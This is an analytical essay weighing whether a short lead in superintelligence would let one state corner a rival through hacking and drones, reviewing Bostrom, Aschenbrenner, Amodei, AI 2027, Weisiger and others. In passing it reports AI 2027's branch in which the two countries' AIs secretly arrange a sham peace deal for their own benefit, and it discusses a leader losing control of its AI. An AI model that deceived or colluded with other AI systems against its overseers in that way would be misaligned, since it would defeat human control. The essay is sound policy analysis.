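# Whether a sudden lead in superintelligence could let one state corner a rival by cyber and military means before the rival catches up

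## What the scenario claims and what has to be true for it to work

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the first state to hold a near-superintelligent AI system would gain a brief but overwhelming superiority over its rivals. In one version of the argument, the leader's AI breaks into the computers that run the rival's power grids, and its drones defeat any force the rival can send against them. The rival has no comparable system and cannot build one in time, so it gives in. The leader might be the United States, China, or a company in either country.

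This scenario is a narrow form of what Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect that once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, a small lead in AI will grow until nobody can close it. The leader would then apply its AI to weapons, gain a military advantage, and use it to neutralise its rivals by threat or by force. The argument assumes that the leader keeps control of its own system, which many AI researchers doubt. The short-window scenario requires less time than the full doctrine. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, suggested that a lead of "mere months" might be enough if AI improved fast enough.

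Governments have begun to hear such arguments. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Expected dates have also moved closer. The same paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

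### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on how capable those humans are. Rendall and colleagues compare AI with the most competent humans, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares it with a well-educated adult and proposes testing it with the cognitive test batteries that psychologists give to people. The choice of standard changes the date on which a developer can say it has reached AGI, and so the date from which people measure its lead over the next developer.

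Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. "Near-superintelligent" means close to that level, with no set threshold.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the phrase in 1965, reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. One of the dangers Ord (2026) lists in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is that this loop would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind.

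The speed at which AI goes from human level to superintelligence matters as much as how capable it becomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff over decades or centuries, a moderate one over months or years, and a fast one over minutes to days, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts. In a fast takeoff, the leader reaches superintelligence before a rival three months behind has reached human-level AI. In a moderate one, both may be advancing beyond human level at the same time, and the rival can see what is happening. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US policy institute IAPS, treats a moderate takeoff as likely to give China time to notice and respond, unless an unexpected breakthrough produces a sudden jump in capability. A scenario that unfolds over months mostly falls in this moderate range.

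Bostrom also coined the term decisive strategic advantage, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state or other actor has such an advantage when its lead in technology and other respects is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis). In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Katja Grace (2014) separates the question of whether one project will gain the advantage from whether it will use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.

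### An edge, a concession, or domination

World domination is very hard to achieve, and much writing about an AI race infers it from claims that support far less. A leader with a military edge would probably win a war, perhaps with heavy losses. A leader that can coerce its rival could make it give way on one issue, such as a disputed territory, because refusing would hurt the rival more than complying. Lasting domination means that the rival can neither resist now nor recover later. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* makes the related point that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, perhaps even safety from attacks that nobody has yet invented.

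Mateusz uses Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq to show that a state can have an edge over its opponents and still be far from dominating them. The United States was stronger by every measure in all three wars, yet it failed to get the political order it wanted. These wars are good evidence against quick domination but weaker evidence against quick coercion, because the United States was trying to remake or prop up a state over many years, which is harder than extracting a single concession from a government that stays in office. Iraq is the weakest example, since the invasion did remove the government it targeted.

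The early nuclear age is a closer parallel, because the leading state knew its advantage would expire. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, describes a period from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, while Soviet scientists, helped by spies, worked to catch up. Senior American officers argued for a preventive war, but President Eisenhower was appalled by how many people it would kill, and the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Pimpale therefore defines an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues developing.

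In Pimpale's version, which is easier to test than Bostrom's, a single concession could turn into domination. Suppose the leader can force its rival to give up only one thing, and chooses the rival's AI programme. If the rival really stops, it never catches up, and an advantage that should have lasted months has no time limit. According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance doctrine is supposed to end this way, with the leader forcibly halting every other AI programme and so making its position permanent. But a halt lasts only as long as the leader can verify it and punish breaches, so the leader would need sources of pressure it could sustain.

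Coercion may also require a state to reveal what it can do, which is a bigger problem for hacking than for drones. Pimpale separates capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that stop working once the target knows about them. A state can display its drones and still use them. Secret access to a rival's power grid is closer to the kind that stops working, because engineers who learn of an intrusion can repair or disconnect the system. A leading state that relies on hacking may have to carry out part of its threat before anyone believes it, which helps the victim find the vulnerability.

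### Months behind, and how much that means

The lag is how long after the leader the rival reaches the same capability. The capability gap is how much more the leader's AI can do than the rival's at a given moment. People use "six months behind" for both, but the gap can grow enormously while the lag stays the same.

The economist Li Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows how a constant lag in time can produce a growing gap in capability. It rates AI capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, with about 15 months for the first half and 3 for the second, because better AI speeds up the research. If a rival follows the same path three months later, the gap between them is about 0.04 when the leader is three months in and about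 0.5 when the leader reaches 1. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario, not to make a forecast.

Whether the leader's AI can overpower the rival's defences depends on how far ahead it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates this with numbered capability levels. Winning may take a long lead, such as level 30 against level 15, in which case a rival at level 29 would be safe enough. Those who favour racing seem to imagine instead that at some level an AI can beat anyone even one level below.

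The lag is also a poor guide to how long a rival needs to catch up if the leader stops. It measures how long ago the leader was where the rival is now, while the scenario depends on how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level. In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted. At the start, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

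### The window

The leader's advantage is useful only during a window, the period in which the leader can use it and the rival cannot yet answer. New AI does not open that window on the day it is finished. The leader first needs conversion time, the time to turn the AI into tools, weapons and forces that work. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' reminder that even the most brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. After that the leader needs time to use what it has built, until it reaches a result that the rival cannot reverse. In its simplest form, then, the scenario works only if

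*lag > conversion time + time to an irreversible result.*

The scenario depends heavily on the word "irreversible". The leader needs a result that the rival could not undo even with its own AI, such as the loss of the means to build that AI. If power returns after three weeks and the government is still in place, the leader has done damage but gained little else. A promise the rival makes under threat in month six is of little use if the rival can break it by month eight.

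Hacking can meet this condition much more easily than a newly built drone fleet can. Suppose, for illustration, that the lag is seven months and the leader needs two months to turn its AI into a working software tool, leaving five months to use it. If the rival's government yields for good after four months of pressure, the leader wins with a month to spare, but if it holds out for six, the rival's own system arrives first. A drone fleet that takes two years to build would enter service seventeen months after the rival catches up, too late to exploit this lead however well it worked. A state that already owns the aircraft and needs only better software to fly them is in a much better position, because its preparation time would be closer to two months than to two years.

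The example has so far assumed that the window stays open until the rival's AI matches the system the leader started with, but the rival may need much less than that. To blunt an attack on its power grid, it needs AI good enough to find and fix weaknesses in the rival's own systems, and it may have that well before it could mount a similar attack. Suppose it reaches that point in month four and has a conversion time of one month, while engineers install the repairs. The window then closes in month five, and the leader can use its software tool for three months instead of five. Theft could shorten the window further. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any lead short-lived, and a rival that stole the model itself in the first month could be working on its defences before the leader's tool was ready.

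Supporters of the scenario can reasonably reply that by month seven, when the rival has the AI that the leader had at the start, the leader has made seven more months of progress. If the leader's newest system can defeat defences that the rival built with the older one, the window is still open. Grace also infers from Bostrom that when progress is accelerating, a project that starts just behind the leader can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. So the simple inequality holds only where defences, once good enough, stay good enough. This is plausible for something like a substation with manual controls that no computer can reach, but much less so for a contest between two pieces of software that both sides keep improving.

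Each quantity depends on different facts. The lag depends largely on copying, theft and access to computing power. The gap depends on how fast AI improves AI, and it determines whether a rival that has matched the leader's old system is any safer. Hackers need no factories, so the main doubt about attacks on a power grid is the time to an irreversible result, which depends on whether the attackers can keep the power off long enough for a government to give way. Drones require factories, supplies and training, so the doubt starts earlier, with the conversion time. Nuclear weapons raise a more basic problem, because a rival that could still retaliate after a first strike can threaten to do so from the first day, whatever its AI can do. Such a rival might also see the window coming and act before it opens.

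## The case that a lead of months would be enough

### A lead compared with the speed of takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether one project can dominate the others depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff. In the big technology races of the twentieth century, the second country typically arrived a few months to a few years after the first, and his argument does not require a larger gap between AI projects. A fast takeoff would be over before the second project could respond. If takeoff lasted decades, several projects would become enormously more capable together, and none would get far enough ahead to dominate.

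In a moderate takeoff, an ordinary lead may or may not be enough, and Bostrom worked through an example in which it is. The leader is six months ahead. It needs nine months to get from human level to what he calls the crossover, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore has strong superintelligence in month twelve, while the follower reaches the crossover only in month fifteen. For those three months the follower still depends mainly on human researchers, and Bostrom thought the leader could use the time to shut down its competitors permanently.

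The result depends on the last stage being short. If it took two years instead of three months, the follower would reach the crossover when the leader was only a quarter of the way through that stage, and neither would have a superintelligence. The example also assumes that a superintelligence could disable a rival project within three months. Later writers have been more specific about how it could do this.

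### Two years or two months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case in 2024. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, working day and night on new weapons. They would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, twentieth-century armies would have gone from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

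Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world. The US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, and the Iraqis had had time to dig in. Attackers normally need three to five times as many soldiers as dug-in defenders. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

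At a century of progress per decade, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 to 30 years that the coalition had, but a lead of six months would equal only five years. A military with equipment five years newer than its opponent's does not have that kind of advantage, so the Gulf War supports Aschenbrenner's claim about years much better than his claim about months. The 100 hours are also a little misleading as a measure of speed, because the coalition first spent more than five months moving its forces into place and more than five weeks bombing.

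His claim about months assumes that progress speeds up once AI does AI research. He thinks a few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The leader might not need decades' worth of new weapons, because the first superintelligences, even before wide deployment, might hack well enough to shut down an older military. He also mentions small drone swarms that threaten the lives of opposing leaders, and new biological weapons. He hedges these claims more than the rest, calling it "plausible" that months could be decisive and saying that "perhaps" the first systems would suffice, whereas he writes that a lead of a couple of years "would mean complete dominance".

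Aschenbrenner's boldest claim is that the advantage would hold even against a nuclear deterrent. He expects that better sensors would locate the submarines and mobile launchers that are safe today because they are hard to find. Vast numbers of tiny drones would disable nuclear forces on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. To show what missile defence can already do, he cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%". Those missiles carried conventional explosives, and at the same interception rate three out of 300 nuclear warheads would get through.

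Most of this requires factories, and Aschenbrenner ties it to a lead of years. For a lead of months, he lists hacking, small swarms and biological weapons. So a rival cornered within months would probably still have its nuclear arsenal, unless the hacking that shut down its military also disabled its nuclear forces.

### Superweapons that leave the deterrent standing

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, explicitly distinguishes superweapons from a "strategic monopoly". The superweapons it describes include a new generation of drones and an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could wreck a state's infrastructure. Either would give its owner a great advantage, but the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a strategic monopoly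 would have removed that possibility too. The paper says a state that alone possesses superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs, a comparison that Amadori and colleagues quote.

That comparison supports a short timetable less than it seems to. Cortés needed more than two years to take the Aztec capital, and most of his army came from the Aztecs' local enemies.

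An attack on power grids, backed by drones, would therefore leave the rival's deterrent intact. It could give the leader a great deal of leverage, but the rival could still destroy the leader's cities. Hendrycks and his co-authors also treat a bid for monopoly as a danger and do not recommend it. They expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that seems about to succeed, and they call this deterrent MAIM.

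### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also supports the argument. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei finds it hard to see how other states could defend themselves if one state's military owned the whole "country" and they had nothing equivalent. He compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. He has a stake in the conclusion, because Anthropic supplies AI to US defence and intelligence agencies and campaigns for limits on chip sales to China.

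His main military example is the drone swarm. Millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by a powerful AI and all coordinated by a stronger one, could be "an unbeatable army". AI would design better drones, speed up their manufacture and make them harder to jam. He notes that drone warfare is already happening in Ukraine, though the drones there are not yet fully autonomous and are a tiny fraction of what might be possible.

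Amodei also considers the objection that rivals would find countermeasures. He replies that they would need their own drones and much better cyberdefence, and that only a comparably powerful AI could provide these in sufficient quality and number. He allows that hacking may not inherently favour the attacker, but thinks nobody could defend against the state with the strongest AI. This is a strong claim, because it implies that a rival's existing engineers, manual controls and spare equipment would do little to protect it. He also worries that the leader could keep extending its lead, since each generation of AI helps to build the next.

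He is less certain than Aschenbrenner about nuclear weapons. He says powerful AI might or might not find ways to track submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons or interfere with the satellites that detect launches, but the stakes are too high to assume it won't. He adds that even without a technical breakthrough, the attacker might bet that the defender won't use its weapons, because a government might be unwilling to start a nuclear war over a drone swarm, even one that could conquer it.

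In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei quantifies the gap in years. He writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He imagines 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He says only that a three-year gap "could be" that one-sided, so he offers little direct support for the claim that a six-month gap would be enough.

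Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to hold this advantage. He writes that they should "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and that a coalition that dominated AI could contain autocracies and limit what they do with the technology. In earlier essays that Amadori and colleagues quote, he hoped that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A rival government might not see much difference between the containment he describes and conquest.

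### How *AI 2027* plays it out

The most detailed account of a lead measured in months is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a fictional story about an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind, although it has stolen one of OpenBrain's models. DeepCent's AIs multiply the pace of research by 10 and OpenBrain's multiply it by 25, mainly because OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and all of China has 10 percent. Each month, OpenBrain therefore does 15 more months' worth of research than DeepCent, measured at the pace of humans working without AI. By November DeepCent is three months behind.

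In the scenario, American defence officials sum up the argument when they ask whether a six-month lead in AI could make a state so good at cyberwarfare that its opponent would be "blind and defenseless". Chinese leaders reach similar conclusions, and by November the General Secretary understands that AI might let the United States easily bring about regime change in China. But the officials' question is one of several "what if" questions, and the rest of the story does not confirm that a six-month lead would have this effect.

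From there the story splits in two. In one version OpenBrain keeps racing. Its AI gets far ahead, yet both countries build new drones, missiles and interceptors until 2029, when they sign a sham peace deal that their AIs have secretly arranged for their own benefit. In the other version OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer and loses its lead. It regains the lead with computing power that the US government makes other American companies sell. The president then chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 40 percent, including the slowdown caused by defending against them, but do not stop it. This version also ends in a deal, on terms that favour the United States.

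So neither ending shows a lead of months forcing a quick surrender. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the leading country to gain a decisive military advantage unless the two sides reach an agreement, but in their story this requires a military build-up as well as better software. They also suggest in a footnote that AI may eventually favour the defender in cyberspace. The advantage they describe starts from a gap of two or three months, but it is closer to Aschenbrenner's lead of years than to his lead of months.

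The *AI 2027* authors have since changed their advice but not their view of what a lead would do. In July 2026 they published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind both scenarios, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Tremlett (2026) lists six authors for the new scenario, including four of the five who wrote *AI 2027*.

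In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published the same summer, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for AI to take over all AI research. He still thinks a large lead would be dangerous. He called a monopoly on AI terrible and wanted other companies and countries to be able to catch up with the leader. He is less worried than before about the United States moving first, and now thinks it should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. The authors give a plan like theirs only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

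### What the authors defend and what they assume

The argument holds only if AI capability grows very fast, the rival cannot copy it, the leader quickly turns it into usable force, and the leader is willing to use that force. Most of the argument is about the first condition.

Bostrom works out what would follow if growth were fast. Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue that fast growth is likely. Amodei bases this partly on experience at Anthropic, where AI already writes much of the code and speeds up work on the next model. In early 2026 he thought AI might be able to build its successor by itself within one or two years. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate how much AI speeds up research at each stage. Hendrycks and his co-authors need only show that such growth is possible, because they are warning about it.

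None of them takes secrecy for granted, and Aschenbrenner argues that it does not yet exist. He thinks China could build enough chips with older technology, and notes that in ten years it has added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expects the main American advantage to be better algorithms, which might be worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power, but he calls it trivially easy for China to infiltrate American laboratories. A rival that stole a finished AI system that does research, and took fewer precautions, could even overtake the leader. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) similarly warns that superintelligence might give its owner an "unmatched strategic advantage" but that American laboratories are open to Chinese spying and sabotage. Both argue that the United States would first have to protect its lead.

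Amodei's argument relies more on chips. He writes that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, so refusing to sell it chips would hold it back during the period that matters, though for no more than a few years. His argument supports a longer lead than the one in the short-window scenario, and it does not depend on keeping every secret.

A leader may also need to hide how far it has got, because a rival that knows it is about to lose can prepare or attack. In *AI 2027*, China learns about OpenBrain's best model and the plans for the next one before losing its last spy. Plan A, in which inspectors check both countries' data centres, gives a secret project less than a 10 percent chance of success, according to a reader's quotation on the AI Futures Project's blog. That estimate assumes a working agreement, so it is a weak guide to an open race, but it suggests that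 Plan A treats a large AI project as hard to hide from a rival that is looking for it.

The argument that a lead of months would be enough depends on turning superintelligence into force quickly, but this is its least defended step. Aschenbrenner offers reasons to think that years would be enough, but for months he mostly names capabilities that would be decisive if they worked, and he admits that unknown frictions could slow everything down. Amodei notes that the speed of the physical world may limit powerful AI, and that many of its effects on society could come a few years after the AI itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of American car factories, which make about a million cars a month, might yield 100,000 robots a month, and their scenario projects a million a month by the middle of 2028. Even this fast buildup would take longer than the three-month lead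 that OpenBrain holds in the scenario in late 2027.

Whether the leader would act depends on its government, and the authors disagree about this. Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States would not need to attack. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that once it was clear America would win, it would offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits if China accepted limits on AI. China would accept because it had no better option. The offer therefore works only if China believes that America could, and perhaps would, defeat it. Aschenbrenner also wants the leader to be able to spend time on safety, for example by slowing down for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, but that would use up the whole of a six-month lead.

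Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discusses the incentive to strike first in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons in 1947, while it had none. Americans rejected the idea because they "weren't psychos", he writes, but he thinks von Neumann's logic was sound. Superintelligence would make the temptation stronger, since the leading country might be able to change a rival's government without bloodshed. A country three months behind would see this coming, and Alexander thinks it might consider bombing the leading country's data centres before the three months were up.

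## The case that a lead would not be decisive

Sceptics make two independent objections to the idea that a lead in AI would let one state dominate another. They argue that the lead would be too short to use, and that a major power would not submit even to a state with a long lead. A lead of two or three years, like the one Aschenbrenner describes, would leave plenty of time, but the rival might still refuse to give in.

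Both objections respond to ideas that spread among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists them: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate permanently.

### Why a lead might not last

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that competition in AI has no finish line. The space race could be won by reaching the Moon, whereas military AI is a continuing build-up of capabilities. New weapons have always spread to other states that could build them, and Arbel and Tokson expect AI to spread faster because software is easier to copy. A leading state that speeds up its own progress may therefore speed up its rivals' progress too.

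Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that extra computation at this stage would make models more capable, but did not know whether the approach would work at scale. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1.

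The example is weaker evidence about a secret military lead. A state that planned to use its AI against a rival could keep the system to itself, and the rival would have no proof that the new approach worked. Arbel and Tokson expect spies to make up for this, since AI companies keep their models in networked data centres that are easier to break into than classified nuclear sites. But a four-month lag is still long enough for the short-window scenario, which needs a lead of only months.

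Some technological leads last for decades, and Arbel and Tokson give as examples stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a document, and argue that advances in AI spread more easily, through published papers, access to competitors' models and researchers who change jobs. But frontier AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips and so depends on lithography that has not spread, which weakens the contrast. Arbel and Tokson accept that the American lead rested largely on chips, data and capital before o1, but they think o1 moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate.

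Catching up may also take fewer resources than leading. *Against racing to AGI* takes this argument from Brundage and Werner, who point to diminishing returns from computing power and data. If, for example, each step up in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the step before, a leader with ten times its rival's computing power is only one step ahead. The rival can narrow that gap by training its model on the leader's outputs. A one-step lead may not be enough if winning requires being many steps ahead.

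Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this could fail if AI systems keep finding more efficient algorithms, because those gains might not shrink as the gains from computing power do. Arbel and Tokson are more confident that the gains would shrink. They note that under the scaling laws, each tenfold increase in resources brings roughly the same improvement, and they conclude that rivals would catch up soon after their own AI began to improve itself. But scaling laws measure what more computing power and data achieve with a given method, so they are little help in predicting how fast AI could improve the method. As in Gan's model, a rival whose AI starts improving itself late may also stay the same amount of time behind while the gap in capability grows.

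Theft could shrink a lead even if the leader were advancing quickly. *Against racing to AGI* refers to a five-level scale of computer security whose top level means keeping out the best-resourced state hackers. Observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and the paper considers it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could get them to level 4 or 5. A rival that can steal each new model cannot fall far behind if it has the skill to run and improve what it steals. The paper allows that AI might eventually help companies prevent theft, so this limit on the lead could disappear just when the lead matters most.

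These doubts sway the two philosophers less than their paper's title suggests. They model the race as a game in which two states each choose to race or hold back, and the payoffs only rank the outcomes. At first, a state that races alone gets 4, and if both hold back, each gets 3. Doubts about a decisive advantage lead them to cut the 4 to a 3, and they say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. But with their numbers, racing still never does worse than holding back. It ties if the rival holds back and earns 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore depends heavily on the further claim that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

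An intelligence explosion could still produce an enormous gap before any rival could copy or steal the leader's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and an uncontrolled AI would give no state an advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. The risk of losing control makes a successful bid for domination less likely. But if the leader did lose control, the rival would face an uncontrolled AI instead, and a government that underestimated the risk could still attempt domination.

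### Turning AI into power

A state that keeps its lead must still turn it into power over its rival. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, former Obama administration security official Jacob Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically convert into geopolitical dominance. He assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and asks what the United States or China could gain from it. The AI would have to carry out particular valuable tasks, and do so cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. In some cases, he writes, the conversion could prove unworkable.

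He proposes five ways AGI could shift the balance between the two countries: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over the AI, and the political effects of these changes. Economic growth takes time to turn into military strength, and losing control of the AI could leave the leader weaker than before. The short-window scenario depends almost entirely on the new military capabilities.

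*Against racing to AGI* cites work by Ding and Dafoe that supports Stokes on the military part. They think it rather unlikely, based on the history of earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity, that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, dominance depends mostly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly holds that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if a state had integrated it into its military capabilities.

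Stokes divides the emergence of AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to reach it, one has it alone, and both have it. The short window is the third phase, but the choices that decide its length begin earlier. CNAS recommends that the United States track how close each country is, run an exercise to test when it might intervene to stop China from reaching AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first. A state that is behind could also act before the leader does. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report as saying that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and that such cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

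Stokes warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or if nobody can observe its arrival. This could help the rival, because a leader that does not realise how far ahead it is will not exploit its advantage in time. It could also help the leader, because a rival that cannot see the leader's progress will not know when to act.

### Why a genius can lose a battle

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) makes the fullest argument that even a long lead would not bring quick victory. He thinks that AGI might help an army make better and faster decisions, but that war limits what a state can gain from either advantage.

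Weisiger first argues that unpredictability limits what better decisions can achieve. Opponents in war learn to vary what they do, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, even a perfect player can expect to beat someone who chooses at random only one time in three. Weisiger concludes that a perfect intelligence would still be defeated a significant share of the time and would suffer losses even when it won. He points to Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had seen through the plan sooner and moved their forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. An AGI planning the attack might have found the best gamble available, but the attack could still have failed.

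Acting randomly stops an opponent from guessing the next move, but it does not help against an opponent with better moves. In rock, paper, scissors, a player with a fourth move that beat the other three could win every round, however randomly the other player chose. Supporters of the scenario mostly predict new moves of this kind, namely better weapons and better hacking tools. This part of Weisiger's argument therefore applies better to an AI that commands an army than to one that designs its weapons.

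His next argument, which does not depend on guesswork, is about prepared defences. Modern firepower destroys any force that gathers in one place, so defenders spread out and hide. They also combine different kinds of weapons and give up ground to gain time. Weisiger thinks that no amount of intelligence can "reason around a well-prepared defense". Even if an AGI found the way through with the fewest losses, those losses would still be heavy. Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War, but Weisiger draws a different lesson from that kind of victory. He thinks the later Iraq War showed that a military unprepared for modern battle should not fight a conventional war against an elite opponent. AI would widen the gap between two such militaries, but it would give its owner less of an advantage against an advanced military that did not use AGI.

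A new military AI might also have undiscovered weaknesses. Current systems solve hard problems but also make elementary mistakes, and Weisiger expects a motivated enemy to look for such failures and exploit them. The leading state could test for them before deploying the system, but testing would use up some of its lead.

Faster decisions raise hopes of what Weisiger calls wonder weapons, such as a fully disarming cyberattack or sensors that make the whole battlefield visible. He accepts that these would change war dramatically. But each innovation prompts a counter-innovation, as drones have prompted jamming and netting in Ukraine, and the weapon that gives one side its advantage becomes the other side's main target. The army with AGI would have to keep replacing what it lost, so its rate of production would limit what its AI could achieve. He adds that AI well below the level of AGI would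 provide much of the benefit of speed, so the rival might have it too.

He allows a partial exception for cyberspace, where he thinks AGI could most plausibly outperform humans by a wide margin, because it might be far better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But he thinks that even much better cyberattacks would fall far short of leaving an enemy defenceless. No cyberattack has disabled a whole society, not even in Ukraine, where Russia has every incentive to use its full arsenal. Defenders also keep some critical systems physically separate from outside networks, and he says that AGI would have no reliable way across this "air gap". The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, did cross an air gap. But it was aimed at one kind of facility, and an attacker that wanted to force a government to submit would need many such successes at about the same time.

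### Victory without control

Weisiger's last argument is that even a decisive victory in conventional war might gain the leader little politically. His examples are Afghanistan and Iraq, which Mateusz also uses, and he thinks AGI might make it even harder to impose a government on a defeated country. AI-written propaganda can spread confusion, but no wording can persuade soldiers and citizens to act against their core interests. People who suspected that friendly messages came from an enemy's AI would probably resist more stubbornly. Nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents with no nuclear weapons, so he doubts that even a nuclear monopoly would reliably win everyday international disputes.

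A leader would not have to govern the rival to win a concession, but it would have to constantly enforce the most important one, an end to the rival's AI programme. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting victory would require conquering the rival, threatening annihilation credibly enough to force its permanent subordination, or destroying its ability to do AI research and continually monitoring it.

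Monitoring data centres is much easier than governing a country, at least while frontier AI needs large data centres. *Against racing to AGI* expects monitoring to get harder as chips and algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training across many sites. An inspector who could find every important project in the first year might miss most of them by the tenth. The leader would then have to control ever more of the rival's society, or get so far ahead that a hidden project no longer mattered.

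Weisiger concludes that if policymakers agreed that an early lead had only limited value, they would have less reason to hurry, keep their work secret or attack a rival that was about to succeed. But he recognises that military AI would be destabilising if leaders accepted the stronger claims about it.

### Lessons from wars between humans

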